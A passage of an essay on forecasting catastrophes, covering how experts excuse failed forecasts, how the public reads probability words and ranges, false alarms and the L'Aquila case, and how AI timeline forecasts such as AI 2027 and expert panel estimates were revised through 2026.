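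After the NIH relaxed its strict rules, thousands of laboratories did the same experiments with few precautions, and no epidemic followed. The alarm was therefore probably false for ordinary work with K-12, and the lack of accidents under the strict rules does not show that the rules prevented any. Berg's defence is still reasonable, because the restrictions delayed most research by only a few years and ended as the evidence came in. Watson is right that the delay did harm, but in 1974 he could not have shown that the danger was imaginary.

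According to AI Impacts, Berg recalled in 2015 that the committee's members had really believed the experiments carried little or no risk, although nobody could say the risk was zero. If so, they could have published a number such as 1%. They did not, so nobody can check what Berg recalled forty years later against an estimate from the time.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that such recollections are unreliable. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts were, on average, about as accurate as someone who gave every answer the same probability. When he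 later asked some of them what they had predicted, they tended to remember giving whatever had happened a higher probability than they actually had.

Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if their main rivals were right. For example, an expert might be 80% confident in their view and expect an outcome with 90% probability if it is right, but only 30% if the rival view is right. If the outcome does not occur, then by the expert's own estimates, their confidence in their view should fall to about 36%.

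Experts raised their confidence roughly as much as their numbers implied when their forecasts came true, but lowered it far too little when their forecasts failed. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". After a failed forecast, foxes lowered their confidence by about three-fifths of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by about one-fifth. In the example above, a fox would end up at 54% confidence and a hedgehog at 71%.

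The experts gave several reasons for not changing their views further. Some said their forecast was right but early, and others said it had almost come true. Experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union pointed out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded, and those who had expected Canada to break up noted that Quebec's vote for independence in 1995 failed by about one percentage point. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, or argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. Some defended their error as "the right mistake", saying it was better to worry too much than too little. Ehrlich, Sencer and Berg all used a version of this defence.

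Any of these reasons can be true. Quebec's vote, for example, was close. But they are suspicious as a group because experts whose forecasts had come true rarely said that they had almost been wrong. If luck mattered as much as the mistaken experts claimed, it must have made about as many forecasts come true as it made fail.

### Telling a fair defence from an excuse

To judge whether people averted a harm or the warning was wrong, an outsider can start with the warning's original wording. Forecasters can claim that action averted the harm if they originally warned that it would come unless people acted, rather than that nothing could prevent it, and if there is separate evidence that the action worked. The action must also have come after the warning, which rules out most of Ehrlich's claim regardless of how many lives the new wheat saved.

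"Right but early" is a fair defense if the forecaster accepts that each missed date counts against the theory. In an invented example, a forecaster in 1968 was 80% sure that population growth would cause enormous famines. If the theory was right, there was a 70% chance that the famines would come by 1980, a 20% chance that they would come later in the 1980s and a 10% chance that they would come after that. When 1980 had passed without them, the forecaster's confidence in the theory should have fallen from 80% to about 55%, and by 1990, if they still hadn't come, to about 29%. Moving the date while staying 80% sure would have been an excuse.

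Whether "it almost happened" is a good defense of a failed forecast depends on the probability the forecaster gave. The close vote in Quebec supports someone who gave independence a 45% chance, but not someone who gave it 95%. The defense is also stronger if the forecaster said in advance what would count as a near miss, because after the event almost anyone can think of a small change that would have made the forecast come true.

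The right-mistake defence justifies a decision, so it has to account for what people lost by acting on the warning. Acting on a 5% risk is sensible if the harm it would prevent is more than twenty times as large as the loss it causes. But the forecaster must also have told the people who bore that loss that the risk was 5%. Berg's committee at least admitted that it did not know. Ehrlich told people the famines were certain, so he cannot fairly claim that he was only being careful.

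A stopping rule makes it easier to judge whether to withdraw a warning, because the forecaster has already said what would show the warning was wrong. But a bad rule could lead officials to stop too soon and leave people unprotected, since a virus may spread unseen over the summer. A rule for swine flu would therefore have needed a condition for starting again. Forecasters should be free to depart from their own rule if they learn something they did not anticipate when they wrote it, as long as they publish the reason and a new rule.

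Ehrlich once gave a forecast of roughly this kind. In the Grist interview, a reader asked how likely the planet was to be habitable in 50 years. He put the chance at perhaps 97% for at least a scattered group of people, and maybe 10% for large numbers living as Americans do. He did not define "large numbers", but the forecast has a date, 2054, and two probabilities that anyone can score.

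## Telling the public about uncertainty, changed numbers and false alarms

David Sencer's swine flu memo used the phrase "strong possibility", and no reader could have known from it that experts privately put the chance at 2% to 20%. Psychologists have since tested how people understand such wording, whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, how people react when a forecast changes, and whether false alarms make them ignore the next warning. Most of these studies were about weather, climate or ordinary statistics, so their results apply to forecasts of global catastrophe only by analogy.

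### Words and numbers

The IPCC expresses probabilities with a fixed list of phrases. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC's authors had in mind.

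The volunteers read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the sentence gave no numbers, their median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's limit of 10%. Giving people the IPCC's list of definitions helped only a little. Printing the range beside each phrase worked better. It cut the share of best guesses outside the official range from 53% to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still too high.

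Budescu and a larger team then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 people. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that, with words alone, only 16% of readings of "very unlikely" and 19% of readings of "very likely" fell within the official range. Adding the numbers roughly doubled both, to 32% and 37%. Fordham University, where Budescu works, says the vast majority had taken "very likely" to mean around 70%.

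So even when shown the numbers, about two-thirds of people misread the strongest phrases. Budescu proposes changing the definitions to match how people already use the words. When his team tried this on British and Australian answers, agreement rose from 26% to about 40%. Part of that gain came from widening the extreme categories, since more answers fall within a wider range. A broader "very unlikely" would also make it harder to tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 10% one.

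Words such as "likely" may well add nothing once a forecast gives numbers. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 Americans and Canadians an invented intelligence forecast about civilians in danger. The forecast used a word from NATO's list, the word's numerical range (60% to 90% for "likely"), or both. Among people who had also seen NATO's full definitions, 40% of those given only the word made a best guess within the right range, compared with 69% of those given only the numbers and 69% of those given both. More than a third of the people who saw only a word answered between 49% and 51%.

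Some of this gap is trivial, since a person who has just read "60% to 90%" only has to repeat it. The forecast was also about whether half the civilians would survive, and the word "half" may have prompted some of the 50% answers. But the result is consistent with Budescu's, and neither study gives forecasters a reason to use words without numbers.

The choice of words matters too, even when two phrases suggest the same probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability". People thought both meant roughly 15% to 25%. In one experiment, 802 British people read how likely the IPCC considered 3°C of warming, then guessed how many out of 100 scientists would agree. They guessed 42 when the wording was "unlikely",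 59 when it was "a small probability" and 62 when it was "a 10–33% probability". In another experiment, 60% of people asked for an "unlikely" rise in sea level picked a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% of those asked for one with "a small possibility".

Forecasters usually give catastrophes low probabilities, and someone who hears that a disaster is "unlikely" may conclude that most experts have dismissed it. But in the 802-person experiment, the wording did not change how worried people were, and it made no clear difference to how much they thought experts agreed when the projected warming was higher than they already expected. The effect may therefore be weaker for forecasts that sound extreme anyway.

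Forecasters have their own reasons to prefer words to numbers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found in two experiments that people choose their language strategically when they want to persuade. In one of them, academic researchers described their findings to government policymakers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when a forecaster had given an event a low probability, people judged the forecaster more credible for having used a number if the event happened, and for having used words if it did not. Most catastrophes with a low probability do not happen, so a forecaster who cares mainly about reputation will usually do better by using words.

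### Admitting uncertainty

Many experts leave out the range around an estimate because they fear that admitting doubt will cost them trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These were their average ratings on a seven-point scale:

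| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically clear difference to trust in the number or in its source. The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect, and trust in the source by 0.28, a small one. When the team repeated the test, the caveat again lowered trust in the number but not in the source. Across all five experiments, including the one on the BBC site, numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust.

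People may accept a range partly because they don't notice how wide it is. In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width did not change how uncertain they thought the number was. A forecaster who gives a range of 1% to 50% can't assume that readers will see how much less precise it is than 5% to 10%.

These were estimates of the present or past, and people might judge a forecast differently. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. The range may have lowered trust in the number slightly, but it did not affect trust in the people who produced it.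 In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges had a similarly small effect on trust whether the deaths were current or projected, and vague caveats again lowered trust more than ranges did.

In an earlier set of experiments, however, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans and found that people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. They concluded that ranges may be honest but come "at a cost of eroding public confidence". American politics may partly explain why the results differ, as may the questions themselves, since Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general and Kerr and colleagues asked about the people responsible for a particular figure.

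People also react to ranges in opposite ways, which average results don't show. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite. Publishing a range therefore seems to reduce trust only a little overall, but some people will hold it against the forecaster.

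### When the number changes

Readers of a revised forecast learn the new probability and which way it moved. In five studies, Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, gave people two successive expert forecasts of the same event, such as a landslide, an earthquake or an effect of climate change, and asked them to predict the experts' next forecast. In every study, people inferred a trend from the two numbers and expected the next change to be in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, found that the effect persisted when people thought about reasons before answering.

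The direction of a revision also affects how people respond to the new number. Sam Maglio and Evan Polman (2016) compared forecasts that had risen from 20% to 30% with forecasts that had fallen from 40% to 30%. Across ten studies, on subjects from climate change to wine, events felt closer to people after a rise than after a fall, and people acted differently even though the final probability was the same.

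When a good forecaster raises a probability from 20% to 30%, people have no reason to expect a further rise to 40%, just as with an asteroid's impact probability. But many forecasters are not this good. The experts Tetlock studied changed their minds too little after a failed forecast, and forecasters who react too slowly tend to make several revisions in the same direction, so people who follow them are right to expect the trend to continue. Forecasters can reduce this problem by moving all the way to their new estimate at once. They can also tell people which changes are normal, as astronomers did when they explained that the impact probability of 2024 YR4 might rise before it fell.

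There is little evidence on whether changing a forecast makes people trust the forecaster less. Kreps and Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise public support at first, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science. Warning people that the number may change appears to do little harm. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that an estimate of Britain's national income was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" had no effect on their trust in the source.

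Together, these results suggest that forecasters do better to mention possible revisions early than to hide the uncertainty and reverse the forecast later. Statisticians routinely revise estimates of national income, usually by small amounts, and few people care. But opponents can use a reversed warning of catastrophe against the forecasters, as President Trump did when he presented the retirement of RCP8.5 as an admission of error. An experiment in which people read a revised number that nobody is attacking probably understates the damage from such a reversal.

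### Crying wolf

If the fable of the boy who cried wolf is right, people will ignore warnings after too many false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this with a computer task in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part. They decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more.

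People who received more false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, but the effect was only moderate. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, leading people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Giving a probability can protect a forecaster's credibility after a false alarm. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is competent, and suppose harm follows 5% of warnings from incompetent forecasters. When competent forecasters say "25%", harm follows 25% of the time. If the forecaster says "25%" and no harm follows, people's confidence in the forecaster's competence should fall only from 50% to 44%. If the forecaster instead says flatly that harm is coming, and competent forecasters who say this are right 90% of the time, a false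 alarm should lower that confidence to about 10%.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other influences on casualties, such as the tornado's strength. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

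Later surveys found a weaker effect or none. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter, and people generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. In another survey, the county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict residents' estimates of it, but it did predict whether they took precautions.

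People may say in a survey that they would take shelter and then not do it, so deaths are the better measure. But casualty figures cannot show why people died, and counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. People may also learn from experience to take warnings less seriously without being able to state a false-alarm rate. False alarms probably do some harm, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

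The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning to reduce false alarms, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less notice. Simmons told the newspaper that this approach had merit. But his own study with Sutter found that false alarms did about as much harm as longer notice did good, so trading one for the other would save few lives.

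People in parts of Oklahoma hear several tornado warnings a year from the same agency and soon find out whether each was right, whereas warnings of global catastrophes such as famine, nuclear winter or climate disaster come decades apart and from different scientists. None of these studies tested whether a failed forecast like Ehrlich's makes people doubt someone else's warning about another danger.

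### L'Aquila

Officials who fear a false alarm can make the opposite mistake of reassuring people too much. Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict a large one from radon gas measurements, and in late March rumours of an imminent earthquake frightened people in the nearby town of Sulmona. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent a commission of experts to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a recorded phone call beforehand, he described the meeting as a "media operation" to reassure the public.

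Shortly before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the small tremors were releasing energy. When the reporter suggested people should have a glass of wine, he agreed. His reasoning was wrong, because it takes about 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, and a series of tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a major earthquake was "unlikely" in the short term but could not be ruled out.

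At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Many families in the area traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's reassurance had persuaded people to sleep inside, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. Eos reports that prosecutors charged the experts over 29 of the deaths, accusing them of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public. Many people abroad wrongly described the case as a trial for failing to predict the earthquake.

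In October 2012 the court found all seven defendants guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, explained the decision in 943 pages and blamed the defendants for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's media operation, Physics World reports. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the scientists' lawyers argued on appeal that prosecutors had shown no clear causal link. In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court confirmed the acquittals a year later, as INGV, the national geophysics institute, announced. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

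The courts thus ended up separating what the scientists said at the meeting from what an official told the public. That seems fair, but the scientists never gave residents a probability, and the official filled the gap with "no danger", in effect a forecast of 0%. The scientists could have based a probability on a 1988 study of earthquake-prone parts of Italy, which had found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks in such a series were followed by a major earthquake within days. That was too low to justify evacuating a city for weeks, but a family who heard "about 2%" could have decided for themselves whether to spend a few nights in the car.

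### Messages about AI risk

Researchers studying messages about AI risk have mostly tested which ones worry people or move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. It recommends beginning with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing recent cases of AI systems misbehaving, and only then turning to catastrophe. Focus groups are good for finding wording that might work, but they cannot measure the size of its effect.

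In three experiments with 10,800 people, those who read about existential risk from AI became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, as described by Neuroscience News). The experiments tested some critics' worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

Researchers surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after the talk, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. These people had chosen to attend a talk about this book, and there was no comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The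 forecast also assumes that AI development is unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to impede it could answer 70% and still think catastrophe is improbable.

None of these studies tested whether people still trust a researcher after learning that the researcher has changed a forecast's probability or date. The press coverage after the *AI 2027* team changed its dates is only anecdotal evidence about this.

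An experiment would be easy to run. Everyone could read that a researcher gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by some date. One group would also read that the figure was 20% a year earlier, another that it was 5%, and a third would read nothing about earlier figures. Half of each group would get a sentence explaining the current figure. Everyone would then guess next year's figure and rate their trust in the researcher. With 300 people in each of the six resulting groups, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.23 standard deviations between any two of them. That is slightly smaller than the drop of 0.28 in trust in the source that a vague caveat caused in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues.

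## How forecasts about AI have been revised since 2022

Since 2022, AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. For much of 2025, though, it advanced more slowly than some of the boldest forecasters had predicted, and a few early warnings about misuse now look too strong. Nearly all the resulting revisions concern what AI will be able to do and when. Forecasters have changed their estimates of the probability of catastrophe much less, and events have barely tested those estimates.

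### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics a total of 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to AI results that then happened:

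| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply together the probabilities each group gave them, and the ratio of the two products would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the four results largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly. Counting them as a single result gives a ratio closer to 3 to 1.

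The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

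Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

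The AI experts in the tournament were less wrong about AI progress than the superforecasters. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' greater accuracy about AI progress does not show that their estimate of the risk is better, because someone can predict test scores well without knowing whether a future AI system will obey people. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions, which covered topics from bioweapons to solar power, and their beliefs about any long-term risk.

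The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A panel that answers the same question twice

Two surveys may disagree simply because different people answered them. To avoid this, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people every month. They are AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The panel has begun to repeat earlier questions.

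The first repeated question was how large AI's impact would be by 2040, measured on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

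These are small changes for nine months in which AI improved a great deal. But individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of people raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. Some of that movement is probably noise, since a person who has not changed their mind may still give a different number nine months later.

The same survey asked about time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An 80% time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

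The experts' forecasts for later years also fit badly with their forecast for 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, yet the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would do so by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. Medians from separate questions need not agree, and an expert might have reasons to expect a slowdown, but the tournament had already shown that simple trend extrapolation can work well.

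The panel's headline date for AGI, 2050, also needs care because it is the median year only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AI can outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

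One of the panel's long-range questions already has an answer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. The forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the proof came surprisingly early. If the chance were the same each year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 8% by November 2026.

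Forecasts for a single year have missed in both directions too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse a survey in which people predicted what AI would achieve in 2025. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

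### *AI 2027* and its title

Epoch AI saw the survey partly as a way to track the worldview behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this detailed scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and ends the year far more capable than people. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

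Unlike many scenarios, AI 2027 was meant as a forecast. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the team had tried to make the broad outline match what it thought most likely, but gave individual details much lower odds. He recalled putting perhaps 10% or 20% on the goals the scenario gives its AI systems.

The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks:

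| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his date earlier five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. This hints that he reacted too slowly to the evidence. Lifland says he at first discounted early dates because people who work on AI safety tend to forecast them. Kokotajlo made his largest move much sooner, in 2020, when he went from about 2050 to 2030.

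Both forecasts moved later during 2025. Lifland cites as reasons corrections to the team's model and a METR trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. In December the team released a new model with later dates, and several newspapers reported a retreat, including The Guardian, under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

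The AI Futures Project objected that some reports had presented 2027 as a confident prediction and had compared the old mode with the new median. The mode and median of a single forecast can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, so comparing one with the other would suggest a two-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

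The complaint is fair, but the team helped cause the confusion. It put the most likely year in the title, and it admits it did not report its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It did not add a note to the scenario explaining the difference until November 2025, seven months after publication.

### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's scenario contained enough numbers to be checked against actual progress. In February 2026 the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means that something the scenario expected to take six months took a year.

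The overall figure was about 65%, but it depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

The scenario overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Coding time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's original model, but 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the team had published. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained an error. The team had also expected the leading company to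 be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated the lead at zero to two months.

By July the team had raised its estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from the team's decision to drop some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low. The team also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 mostly wrong. In that account, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and gives them priority for computing power, and the team thought it would have heard if that had happened.

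People rarely grade their own scenario in public and show how much the grade depends on the method. A grade from an outsider using the same list would still be more convincing, because the result depends on which items the grader drops.

### Shorter dates in 2026

A few months after pushing their forecasts later in 2025, the forecasters began to move them earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

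Much of the change came from new measurements. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Readers could distinguish the effect of the measurements from that of the judgement only because the team listed its reasons separately.

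In August the team added two more ways to estimate the date. One uses revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers write software with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the team assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

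That date depends heavily on guesses about the starting uplift and the doubling time, which are hard to check. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029. Starting from 2 but using the 3.6-month doubling time that the staff surveys suggest gives November 2027.

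Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that those people may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August update also made all the team's forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the team had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed no such slowdown. The change removes a political guess from the forecasts, for the reasons given in "Stating a forecast that people may act on". It also makes the new dates hard to compare with earlier ones, and impossible to test if governments do intervene.

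### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The next revision came from evidence inside an AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports that are also forecasts, because they state how likely its systems are to cause a catastrophe. Among other things, the reports assess whether AI is speeding up AI research. The February 2026 report argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

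Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

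The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then, and that the August report had understated the acceleration.

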